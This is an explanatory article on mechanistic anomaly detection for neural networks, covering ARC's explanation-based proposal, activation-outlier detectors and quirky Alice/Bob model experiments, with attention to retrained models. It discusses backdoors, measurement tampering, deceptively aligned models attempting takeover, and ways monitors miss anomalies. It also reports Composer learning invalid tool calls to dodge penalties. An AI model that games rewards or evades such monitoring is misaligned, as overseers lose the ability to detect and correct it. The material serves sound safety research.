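# Mechanistic anomaly detection when the trusted reference model keeps changing

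## What mechanistic anomaly detection compares, and with what

Mechanistic anomaly detection monitors a neural network's internal computation and flags an output when the network produced it in an unusual way. The detector compares the computation with that in cases people already accept as normal, and nobody has to understand the computation itself. The usual formulation takes one trained network whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the network computes) stay fixed.

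Deployed networks often change. Suppose a firm runs a network that answers customer requests and retrains it every Sunday on the past week's conversations. A month ago, its engineers ran a few thousand ordinary requests through the network, recorded its internal activity, and fitted a detector to the record. They still use that detector, but they have retrained the network four times since. When an alarm goes off today, they can't tell whether the network handled one request strangely or now handles every request a little differently from last month. To distinguish the two, they need to specify exactly what the detector compares, and with what.

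### The task

*A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, 2024) defines the task in terms of a function *f*, in practice a neural network, and two sources of inputs. On trusted inputs, *f* is assumed to behave normally. Untrusted inputs include both normal and anomalous ones. Whoever builds the detector can inspect the internals of *f* and has a sample of trusted inputs, called the trusted set. They may also have untrusted inputs, but no labels showing which are anomalous. Labels would make this an ordinary supervised learning problem, solved by training a classifier on examples of both kinds. Because there are none, the detector has to rely on a description of normal behavior alone.

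Whether an input counts as anomalous depends on the network *f* as well as on the input. A request that is routine for one network can be anomalous for another. A retrained network is, strictly speaking, a different network, so retraining can change which inputs count as anomalous.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice (or one of a set of Alice-like names) and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained Bob's. The trusted set contained easy Alice questions. The detector had to identify the Bob prompts among much harder questions, with names new to the detector. An earlier experiment, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), also used easy trusted cases and hard test cases, because in practice people may have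 trustworthy data only for the easy ones.

A "mechanism" here is the internal computation by which a network arrives at a given output, but the term has no agreed formal definition. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which introduced the idea, acknowledges that nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. So experimenters use cases like Alice and Bob, where two mechanisms differ under any reasonable definition.

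### The vault

Jenner explains the idea with the example of a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. A network is given a planned sequence of actions, such as locking doors, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The owners choose plans for which the predicted image still shows the diamond. This method is vulnerable to measurement tampering, because a thief can take the diamond and put up a screen with a picture of it, and the image will look just as good. If the network predicts that image correctly, it probably represents the screen internally.

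Jenner gives the network a very simple structure. It first predicts which of three states the vault will be in: diamond safe, diamond stolen in plain view, or diamond stolen behind a screen. It then turns that state into an image. The safe and screened states produce the same image.

Suppose the owners study the network only on plans they wrote themselves and know to be free of tampering. On these plans, the image shows a diamond when the network's "safe" part is active and an empty stand when its "stolen in plain view" part is active. A record of those two links accounts for every output on the trusted set. The network also has a part for the screened state, but that part has never affected an output on these plans, so the record has no entry for it.

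Then a new plan involves a screen. The predicted image shows a diamond, but the "safe" part is inactive. The record contains no case where that internal state produced that image, so the detector flags the plan.

The check doesn't require anyone to know what any of the three parts stands for, including the blank one, which stood for a screen. It uses only which parts were active and what followed from them, so a partial, unlabelled account of the network is enough to catch the theft.

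The toy example is easier than a large network because its three parts are separate, while a large network's mechanisms overlap and share components. A flag means only that a case is unfamiliar. Jenner accepts that some flagged cases will be harmless; the hope is that all the harmful ones will be flagged.

### Neighbouring problems

The original proposal, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, explicitly looks for outliers in how *f* handles an input, whereas many existing tools flag odd inputs. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a network to report what it knows.) In one of the proposal's examples, someone asks a language model whether at least one of two statements is true, and the model says "yes". Suppose that in all the trusted cases it said "yes" because it took the first statement to be true, but in a new case it says "yes" because it takes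 the second to be true. The mechanism is new even though the question and answer look like all the others. Conversely, a model can process a bizarre input through entirely familiar mechanisms.

Fully interpreting a network is a much larger task than detecting an anomaly in it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes an image classifier that can output "airplane" either because the picture has the ordinary features of an aircraft or because it contains a small checkerboard that an attacker has trained the network to respond to. To interpret the network fully, researchers would have to work out how it recognises aircraft and what the checkerboard does to that process. Keenan and colleagues consider this intractable for large models. A detector only has to detect that this "airplane" was produced differently from the trusted ones.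 People can then use interpretability tools to examine that one suspicious case.

The checkerboard is a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger in the input switches it on. Defenders can also search a model for such triggers before any attack. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that does this for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner extracts memorised text from the model, scores suspicious fragments of it, and returns a ranked list of candidate triggers. A mechanistic anomaly detector instead judges a single input that has actually arrived. ARC expects this to be "radically easier" than finding triggers in advance, since the defender already has the attack and only has to recognise it. Backdoor detection also typically assumes a rare codeword or pattern in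 the input, as Johnston and colleagues point out. Anomaly detection makes no assumption about where the odd behaviour comes from.

### What "trusted reference" refers to

"Trusted reference model" can mean any of three things, and changing the weights affects each differently. The trusted set is a collection of inputs. The reference checkpoint is the saved version of the network's weights that the engineers used to run the trusted set. The baseline is the information they stored about normal computation from that run.

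ARC's proposal relies on trusted inputs. It assumes a dataset of situations in which the diamond appears to be in the vault and really is, and on which the network's predictions are reasonable. *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on the same line of research, likewise assumes a model that does what people want on a given dataset, and then considers a new input. Neither assumes that the network is sound in general, since a sound network would leave nothing to detect. In the set-up of Keenan and colleagues, the defender receives trained weights of unknown origin, which may already contain a backdoor. The models that supplied the baseline for Johnston and colleagues had learned Bob's faulty rule along with Alice's correct answers. The "trusted reference model" is therefore best read as a reference checkpoint that is trusted only for its behaviour on the trusted set.

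The baseline depends on both of the others, and a little notation makes this plain. Activations are the numbers that a network computes internally while it processes an input. Write *h*(*x*; *w*) for the activations at some layer when a network with weights *w* processes input *x*. In one of the simplest detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried, the baseline consists of the mean *μ*₀ and the covariance matrix *Σ*₀ of *h*(*x*; *w*₀) over the trusted set, where *w*₀ stands for the weights of the reference checkpoint. The score of a new input is its Mahalanobis distance:

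*d*(*x*) = √[ (*h*(*x*; *w*) − *μ*₀)ᵀ *Σ*₀⁻¹ (*h*(*x*; *w*) − *μ*₀) ]

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the mean of the trusted activations, relative to how much those activations vary in each direction. The same step adds more to the distance in a direction where they vary little.

In the standard task, *w* and *w*₀ are the same. After an update they differ, so the formula subtracts the reference checkpoint's average from the updated network's activations. The trusted set and the reference checkpoint haven't changed, but that checkpoint is no longer the one in use, so the baseline is out of date.

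In a made-up example, a detector compares a single activation with its stored mean of 2 and standard deviation of 0.5 on normal inputs. A certain kind of anomalous input produces an activation of 0.5, three standard deviations below the mean, so the detector flags it. An update then raises the activation by 1.5 on every input, and later layers adjust so that the network's outputs stay the same. Normal inputs now average 3.5, three standard deviations above the stored mean, so they look anomalous. The anomalous input now produces an activation of 2, which matches the stored mean, so the detector treats it as completely normal.

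Retraining the network doesn't change whether anyone tampered with the camera in a plan from the trusted set, but it can change how the network handles that plan. For each new checkpoint, someone therefore has to be willing to claim again that the network handles the plan in the normal way.

Some detectors also depend on another version of the network. Johnston and colleagues passed some activations through sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express activations as a short list of active features. They took the baseline from the model after the Alice and Bob fine-tuning, but the autoencoders had been trained on the base model. These detectors therefore relied on an earlier checkpoint even though the weights were fixed during the experiment.

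### How often the weights move

Weights change for several reasons, and the reason matters to whoever runs the detector. Quantization rounds the weights to lower precision so that the network takes fewer resources to run, and engineers hope this leaves its behaviour unchanged. One-off fine-tuning trains the network further on narrower data in order to change its behaviour; Johnston and colleagues made their quirky models this way. Periodic retraining repeats this extra training on a schedule. Learning during use adjusts the weights as interactions come in, possibly with no separate release at which anyone could check the model.

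Most language model providers release a new named model every few months, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, updated its Tab model much more often. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and handled over 400 million requests a day at the time. Cursor rewarded the model for suggestions that users accepted and penalised it for those they rejected. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting enough fresh user data for another training step took between an hour and a half and two hours.

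*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's larger coding model. Each cycle collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns them into reward signals, and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then runs a set of evaluations to check the new version for regressions, and deploys it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. If it ran continuously at that pace, a month-old baseline would be more than 140 checkpoints behind, but five hours is Cursor's figure for its fastest releases, and the average may well be slower.

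Composer learns from use in discrete steps, so engineers could in principle recompute a baseline between versions. Some check at that point is worthwhile because a routine update can install a mechanism that the developers did not want, as happened in one small case. At one stage, the training process discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid call to a tool such as the terminal. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts then drew no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

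### Measuring a detector

Researchers usually evaluate a detector on test cases for which they know the right answers. The most common metric is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. In the Alice and Bob experiments, the AUROC measures how reliably Bob's prompts score above Alice's.

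To turn a ranking into alarms, though, someone has to choose a threshold, and then the false-positive rate, which is the share of normal cases that the detector flags, matters. Even a 1 percent rate would produce about four million false alarms a day if the detector checked each of Tab's 400 million daily requests and nearly all of them were normal.

An update to the network can raise the false-positive rate without changing the AUROC. Suppose five normal inputs score 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, two anomalous inputs score 5 and 6, and the threshold is 4. The AUROC is 1.0 and the false-positive rate is zero. If an update adds 4 to every score, the anomalous inputs still rank above all the normal ones, so the AUROC is still 1.0, but every normal input is now flagged. A high AUROC on the new checkpoint is therefore not evidence that the old threshold still works.

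## Defining normal by explanation: the Alignment Research Center's proposal

A mean and a covariance matrix describe where a network's activations usually lie, but not how they lead to the output. ARC's original proposal, which Paul Christiano published in November 2022 and describes as joint work with Mark Xu, would instead use an explanation of the network's behavior as the baseline. The vault's owners would first explain why the network predicts pictures of an undisturbed diamond on the trusted set. When a new plan leads to the same predicted picture, they would check whether that explanation also accounts for the new prediction.

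### Explaining a regularity

Predictions that show an undisturbed diamond form a very specific pattern. The picture contains millions of pixels, several cameras show consistent views from different angles, and the diamond keeps its shape and position from one frame to the next. Christiano wants an explanation of why the network's computation produces this pattern on these inputs that refers only to the weights and the inputs, rather than to training having fitted the network to a reality where diamonds stay put. Such an explanation holds for one checkpoint, and an update to the weights may make it false.

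Suppose the network works like a physics simulation. The picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that barely changes. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture still stays the same, but the explanation no longer covers it because the atoms have changed. In Christiano's view, the explanation wouldn't cover even a replica that matched the diamond atom for atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't move them far, but this swap would be a huge disturbance that happened to leave the arrangement as it was.

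In the general version, *f*(*x*) is a number computed from the network's output, such as how strongly the network predicts a safe-looking diamond, and 𝔼[*f*] is its average over the trusted set. For a new input *x*\*, the detector must determine how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − 𝔼[*f*] comes from the reasons that make *f* vary on the trusted set, and how much comes from something new.

### Heuristic arguments

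A proof would have to show, from the weights alone, that a diamond present at one moment will probably still be present at the next. Christiano doesn't expect anyone to manage that for a complex network. ARC looks instead for heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity from the structure of a computation using reasonable default assumptions that later information can overturn. The standard assumption, called the presumption of independence, is that two quantities are unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

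Suppose a hypothetical circuit outputs 1 when two conditions both hold, and each condition holds for half of all inputs. Assuming the conditions are independent, we would estimate that the circuit outputs 1 for a quarter of inputs. If someone then notices that both conditions test the same input bit in the same way, the estimate rises to a half. The first estimate was false, so nobody could have proved it, but it was reasonable until that fact was known.

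Researchers can apply the same reasoning to a neural network one layer at a time. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives covariance propagation as an example. In this method, researchers treat the activations at each layer as if they followed a multivariate normal distribution and calculate what this implies for the next layer. Cumulant propagation adds finer features of the distribution, such as its skew. ARC hopes to break estimates like these into parts and treat each part as a separate reason for the network's behaviour. Christiano mentions causal scrubbing as another possible basis for explanations. This method, from Redwood Research, tests an account of a network by swapping out activations that should not matter if the account is right.

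### The tolerance rule

A full explanation of why the diamond looks safe would probably include many reasons, and tampering could be one of them. ARC points out that even if no trusted plan involved tampering, tampering may still have a small probability on plans of that kind. Nobody has labelled the reasons, so the owners can't simply exclude tampering.

They may, however, be able to limit how much it matters. If they prepare the trusted set carefully, all the bad reasons together should account for only a tiny share of it. They choose a tolerance *ε* larger than that share, and call a set of reasons "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − *ε* of the effect on the trusted set. In the simplest case, the reasons never overlap and have probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ. A set *S* is then plausibly good if

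Σ *p*ₖ (over the reasons *k* in *S*) ≥ (1 − *ε*)(*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)

The score of a new case is the smallest fraction of it that any plausibly good set explains. The detector flags the case if this score is low.

For example, let *ε* be 0.001 and suppose the diamond can appear safe for three reasons. Nobody tries to steal it in 0.9 of cases, a defence stops a thief in 0.0995, and someone tampers with the camera in 0.0005. These add up to 1, so a plausibly good set has to total at least 0.999.

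| Reasons in the set | Share explained | Plausibly good? |
|---|---|---|
| No theft, defence, tampering | 1.0000 | Yes |
| No theft, defence | 0.9995 | Yes |
| No theft, tampering | 0.9005 | No |
| Defence, tampering | 0.1000 | No |
| Any single reason | 0.9000 at most | No |

Suppose the diamond appears safe on a new plan because of tampering. The set containing only "no theft" and "defence" is plausibly good but explains none of this case, so the score is zero and the detector flags the case, without the owners having to know which reason is tampering. If the diamond appears safe because a defence worked, the case passes, since both plausibly good sets include "defence".

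The result depends on *ε*. If *ε* were 0.0001, every plausibly good set would have to include tampering, so the detector would not flag it. If *ε* were 0.1, "no theft" would be plausibly good by itself, and the detector would flag every successful defence.

The rule can also produce false alarms when normal behaviour has many small causes. Christiano imagines a billion equally important kinds of object permanence and an *ε* of one in a billion. The set is still plausibly good without any one kind, so the detector can't distinguish that kind from tampering. In this extreme case, it would flag every normal input. But he generally expects false alarms on familiar inputs to be mild and manageable. He suggests either using a smaller *ε*, which would need a cleaner trusted set, or having the AI choose plans whose reasons occur about as often as they normally do.

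He also requires the reasons to resemble separate terms in a sum. If a set of reasons could include or exclude cases one by one, it could always leave out just the new case and still explain every trusted case, so every new case would look suspicious.

### A good new defence

The defence passed in the example because thieves were fairly common in the trusted set. If they were rare, with shares of 0.9993 for no theft, 0.0002 for defence and 0.0005 for tampering, "no theft" would be plausibly good by itself. The detector would then flag a successful defence just as it flags tampering. Changing *ε* can't fix this, because any tolerance large enough to exclude tampering also excludes the rarer defence.

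ARC treats this as a much more serious source of false alarms. A network may be able to stop a thief, but the detector will flag the defence because the trusted set contained no robberies. The problem arises even when the weights are fixed, and it also applies to any useful mechanism the network learns in a later update.

Christiano still thinks the approach is worth pursuing. He argues that an AI limited to familiar mechanisms could outperform people, because it might find plans that no human could understand but that keep the diamond on camera for the ordinary reason. For some purposes, such as catching a model that is deceiving its developers, it may also be enough to flag every unfamiliar situation for people to investigate. He relies most on a third reply, that a second sensor might distinguish a new defence from tampering.

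Suppose there is a pressure plate under the diamond as well as a camera pointed at it. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or a new defence stops the thief, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is safe. A thief who tampers with both sensors can produce the same readings in a way that doesn't depend on the diamond being safe.

The modified rule applies to the agreement between the sensors. As before, the detector searches for the explanation that covers at least 1 − *ε* of the effect on the trusted set and as little as possible of it on the new input. But the explanation must now also account separately for the camera's reading and the plate's reading on the new input.

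If a thief has tampered with both the camera and the plate, some explanation can meet these conditions and still leave their agreement unexplained. It includes the effect of tampering on each, but not tampering as a cause of their agreement. It can leave that cause out because the agreement on the trusted set came from the diamond being safe. The detector therefore flags the case.

With a new defence, the explanation has to include the link from the defence to the diamond's safety to account for either reading. It also needs the link from the diamond's safety to the sensors' agreement to account for the trusted set. Together these links explain why the sensors agree in the new case, so the case passes.

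Christiano thought this might work for simple explanations such as cumulant propagation. But ARC mostly set the idea aside because the details depend on what explanations turn out to look like.

Commenting on the ARC post, a reader called Vaniver argued that the important cases are typically ones where we want an AI to do something for an unusual reason. If someone asks for a cure for a cancer that nobody has ever cured, there is no earlier success to provide a "normal reason" why the drug works. Vaniver allowed that there might still be a normal reason why a patient looks healthy, but doubted that the same would be true of something like a design for a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to capture its energy.

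Christiano agreed that the patient could be healthy for an unusual reason, as long as the patient appeared healthy on camera for the normal reason. The two-sensor method is meant to draw that distinction. He was more confident in the choice of research problem than in this solution, and thought ARC was unlikely to get far with unfamiliar situations before it had solved the simpler case.

### When good and bad behaviour share a reason

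Oliver Daniels-Koch raised a different objection, that the explanation may still hold when something goes wrong. He was considering a deceptively aligned model, one that behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal. Such a model might answer honestly on the trusted set in order to maximise the number of paperclips, and later attempt a takeover for the same reason. A detector that tolerated new situations would then have no basis for flagging the takeover. Daniels-Koch later decided that this framing was somewhat confused, and that it made more sense to flag every new reason by default and then try to reduce the false alarms, for instance by comparing the common causes of the measurements.

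Jenner agrees that the goal is the same in both cases but considers "the model is pursuing its goals" too shallow an explanation. A better one would also include why the model expects this particular output to serve those goals. Jenner hopes that any sufficiently good explanation of the model's output during a takeover attempt would have to include its belief that it can now succeed. That belief did not influence the model's outputs on the trusted set, so its influence now would be a mechanistic anomaly. Jenner would be uneasy about relying on this defence alone, since the trusted set would already come from a model that was scheming against its developers.

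In the ARC comments, Vikrant Varma objected that deceptive reasoning may already influence the outputs on the trusted set, in which case the explanation will include it. Christiano replied with the example of a model that considers, on every input, whether to tell the truth or turn on its developers. The model always chooses the truth on the trusted set, so an explanation can replace that step with a fixed answer, "tell the truth", and still account for everything the model did there. When the model later decides to lie, the simplified explanation fails and the detector flags the output. This answer would not hold if the model had already lied on the trusted set, unnoticed, often enough to exceed the tolerance, because the simplified explanation would no longer be plausibly good.

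Ramana Kumar worried that the network's concept of "the same object is still there" might resemble the human one only on trusted inputs. On some strange input, the same circuits could then produce the usual picture, and the usual explanation would still apply, even though the diamond was gone. Christiano replied that the method needs only one explanation that covers the trusted set but not the new case. He asked for a concrete example where no such explanation exists, and said he tentatively thought there were none.

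Christiano also asked more generally whether distinct mechanisms for the same result can always be told apart efficiently. For any whole number *x*, *x*ⁿ and *x* leave the same remainder on division by *n* whenever *n* is prime. Occasionally this also happens when *n* isn't prime, as with the Carmichael numbers. These are two different mechanisms for the same result, and mathematicians have efficient tests that tell them apart. Christiano knew of no case with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no efficient way to distinguish them. This is encouraging, but he had no general argument for why an efficient test should always exist.

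### Whether anyone can find the explanations

The proposal works only if someone can produce the explanation. In 2022, Christiano thought there was a good chance that this would be impossible. ARC has since concentrated on the narrower problem of estimating a network's average output from its weights, without relying on a random sample of inputs.

*Competing with sampling* states the goal as a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, every network has an explanation, no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size, that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling could in comparable computing time. The explanation could be as hard for people to understand as the network itself.

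The algorithm also has to be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must not assume that inputs it hasn't examined resemble the ones it has. Suppose a network takes inputs of *n* bits, the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the algorithm finds an output of 1 on all hundred inputs it tries. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic algorithm would put it at 100/2ⁿ, keeping the estimate of 0 for untested inputs because there is no reason to think the hundred represent the rest. This matters for a deceptive model, which might behave well on every sampled input.

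An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so a second version of the conjecture pairs every training procedure with another that builds the explanation during training. If the two procedures took equal time, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

Michael Winer of ARC gives a reason to watch a network as it trains. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the finished code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were that opaque, the only hope of learning its structure would be to record how it formed during training. A firm that keeps training a deployed network would then have to keep recording through every update.

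The results so far are for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) used cumulant propagation to estimate the average output of multilayer perceptrons over random inputs. Multilayer perceptrons are simple networks in which every neuron feeds into every neuron of the next layer. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, their best methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same amount of computation with two hidden layers, and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

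They also estimated the probability of rare outputs, which is closer to what a safety monitor needs. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, their typical error was under 30 percent, even for events that occur on average only once in about 570,000 samples.

A trained network's weights aren't random, however, because training has selected them to do something. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect this is because the method's guarantees hold only for random weights, and they expect to need a record of the training process to handle trained networks. None of their experiments tests whether an individual output had a normal cause.

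In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC also offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, says the ultimate goal is methods for trained networks, which it calls "remarkably hard".

Anomaly detection has become a lower priority at ARC. In his account of the research programme, ARC's Winer lists it as an optional ingredient and says it is "mostly on the back burner" while his colleagues work on why models perform well at all. He writes that he can't begin to explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many of them remain optimistic. He also says ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of structure in trained weights.

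David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, has described obstacles to the programme in a series of posts. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one participant doubted that any procedure could reliably explain a model's scheming without wasting effort on everything else that, like scheming, adds nothing to the model's performance in training. Another participant, who had recently returned to ARC, replied that ARC had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than a year earlier, but that these answers might not be more comforting.

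Christiano, now ARC's executive director, estimates the approach's chances in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals, which include automatically explaining models trained on real-world data, before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

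## Detectors that look for outliers in activations, and their results

ARC's method needs an explanation of why a network behaves as it does, and nobody can yet produce one for a trained network. Other researchers have tried the much simpler method of recording where a network's activations lie on the trusted set, then flagging inputs whose activations lie elsewhere. This works only if an unusual mechanism also produces unusual activations. Johnston and colleagues adopted that as a hypothesis, and their Alice and Bob experiments gave it mixed support.

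### Building the detector

The simplest version fits a separate mean and covariance matrix to the trusted set's activations at each layer, then computes a new input's Mahalanobis distance at each layer. Johnston and colleagues mostly took the activations from the residual stream, a running total that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to.

Engineers can use the score from one layer or combine the scores from all layers. Either way, the input passes through the network only once, so running the detector takes little compute.

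The detector uses the covariance, so it can pick up unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the trusted set, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The distance is about 1.0 for a new input where both equal 1, but about 4.5 where one equals 1 and the other −1, even though each value is still only one standard deviation from its mean.

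The Mahalanobis distance suits activations that form a single, roughly Gaussian cloud. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds that the lengths of image classifiers' activation vectors vary far more, both within and between classes, than they would if the fitted Gaussians were accurate. This makes the distance worse at spotting unfamiliar images, and partly explains why the same detector can do well on one network and badly on another. The paper proposes normalising the vectors before computing the distance.

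A different problem arises when the trusted set has fewer examples than the layer has activations. The examples then don't vary at all in some directions, so the covariance matrix has no inverse, and the Mahalanobis formula requires one. To avoid this, Johnston and colleagues discarded those directions when computing one of their scores. A detector that does this can't detect a new mechanism that shows up only in the discarded directions.

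### Other ways to score an input

The local outlier factor detector stores every trusted activation vector and checks whether a new vector is farther from its nearest neighbours than those neighbours are from theirs. It therefore doesn't assume that the trusted activations form a single cluster. Suppose they form two tight clusters, one for "yes" answers and one for "no" answers. A point halfway between them is close to the overall mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is small, but its local outlier factor is high because no trusted activations are near it.

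With a sparse autoencoder, engineers can list the features that were active at least once on the trusted set, then score a new input by counting its active features that aren't on the list.

All these scores depend on what the activations are, regardless of what they do to the answer. Attribution patching comes closer to ARC's idea by estimating their effect. Take a yes-or-no question, and let *S* be the network's raw score for "Yes" minus its raw score for "No". The engineers want to know how *S* would change if one attention head, a component that moves information between words, produced its average output *ā* instead of its actual output *a*. Running the network again for every head would be slow, so they use the gradient, which measures how sensitive *S* is to that output:

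change in *S* ≈ (*ā* − *a*)ᵀ ∂*S*/∂*a*

If a head's output were the single number 2, its average 0.5 and the gradient 0.4, the replacement would lower *S* by about 0.6. The detector applies the Mahalanobis distance or local outlier factor to the list of estimates for all the heads in a layer. In a variant called probe shift, the engineers estimate how such replacements would affect a probe that predicts the network's answer from an intermediate layer.

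An online detector uses only the trusted set and can judge each input as it arrives. An offline detector also uses a batch of untrusted inputs, without labels showing which are anomalous. Johnston and colleagues compare online detection to a high-stakes setting, where developers need to catch bad behaviour the first time it occurs. Offline detection is more like a setting where developers can collect cases over time and gradually improve the detector.

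The most successful offline score was quantum entropy, adapted from a method for finding poisoned training data. It rescales the activations so that the trusted set varies equally in every direction, applies the same rescaling to the untrusted batch, and finds the direction in which that batch varies most. If the batch mixes Alice and Bob prompts, the difference between the two groups may increase the variation in that direction. The score blends the ordinary Mahalanobis distance with the distance along this direction.

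EleutherAI, which created the quirky models, suggests that offline detection may be easier here because Bob always uses the same rule, so the batch contains many examples of one anomaly. A batch might be much less useful if every anomaly in it were of a different kind.

### The Alice and Bob tasks

For the original experiments, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* introduced twelve sets of questions with two possible answers. In each set, Bob follows a different faulty rule. When asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, he says yes if it lies east of Greenwich, so he is right about Paris but wrong about Sydney and New York. For addition problems, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one higher than it should be. He judges a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

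Every question also has a difficulty rating. For example, questions about small cities count as harder than questions about large ones, and sums count as harder as the smaller of the two numbers increases. The trusted set came from the easiest quarter of the questions, and the test prompts from the hardest.

The 2023 experiments covered 96 quirky models, made by fine-tuning eight language models separately on each of the twelve tasks. The researchers trained a probe at every layer on easy Alice questions, combined all the probes' outputs into one list, and measured the Mahalanobis distance of that list instead of the raw activations. The average AUROC ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 depending on the type of probe. It was nearly perfect on most tasks where the model had clearly learned to treat Bob differently, and the researchers noticed no significant variation between models.

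But every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob, so a detector could succeed just by flagging any prompt without Alice. To prevent this, Johnston and colleagues used sixteen Alice-like names and sixteen Bob-like ones. The trusted set included four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names.

With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B, adding the extra names made detection easier only for modular addition. On the other tasks, detection was no better than in the old version, and often much worse, so the earlier success probably depended partly on the name itself.

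### The same recipe on two models

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in the same way and ran the same detectors on both. With quantum entropy, the mean AUROC was 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. The results for individual tasks show where the gap comes from:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn to treat Bob differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (four tasks for Mistral, five for Llama) | 1.000 on each | 1.000 on each | Yes |
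| Is the city in the Northern Hemisphere? | 1.000 | 0.622 | No |
| Is the city's population above a given number? | 1.000 | 0.538 | Yes |
| Is the review positive or negative? | 0.975 | 0.789 | Yes |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 0.814 | 0.571 | No |
| Is this answer to a science question right? | 0.637 | 0.386 | No |

Llama's average therefore combines perfect scores on the five arithmetic tasks with an average of 0.58 on the five others. On three of those others, Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob on the test questions, so a detector had little to find. Without those three, the average would be about 0.90, but five of the remaining seven tasks are arithmetic. The population result is the most worrying, because Llama did learn Bob's behaviour on that task and the detector did little better than chance.

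The detectors did badly on the science questions for a different reason. The correct answer was "true" for more than 99 percent of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99 percent of the hard ones. So when Bob disagrees with Alice on a hard question, he nearly always says "true", which is also the usual answer in the trusted set. In EleutherAI's earlier tests on Mistral, one online detector had an AUROC of only 0.08 on the science questions where the two disagreed. It almost always ranked Alice's prompts as more anomalous than Bob's, probably because it had learned to treat the answer "true" as normal.

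A shift like this doesn't always prevent detection. In the population task, the correct answer was "yes" for every easy Alice question and for none of the hard ones, but quantum entropy still separated Mistral's Alice and Bob prompts perfectly.

Bob's rule often gives the right answer, in which case he agrees with Alice. With quantum entropy on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.964 where they disagreed and 0.926 where they agreed. Where they agreed, the answers alone could not have identified Bob, so the detector must have been using something else, though that could still have been the type of name rather than the rule.

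Even a detector with a perfect AUROC still needs a threshold. The AUROC measures how well the detector separates hard Bob prompts from hard Alice prompts, but the baseline comes from easy Alice prompts. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations on the population task, the hard Alice prompts were clearly separated from the easy ones in a middle layer. A threshold based on the easy prompts could therefore produce many false alarms on hard Alice prompts. The 2023 researchers had already warned that this might make thresholds difficult to choose.

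### Do estimated effects beat plain activations?

Online detectors generally did somewhat worse than offline ones. These are their mean AUROCs in the 2025 paper by Johnston and colleagues:

| What the detector examines | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution patching | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
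| Attribution patching | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Count of unseen features | not given | 0.737 |

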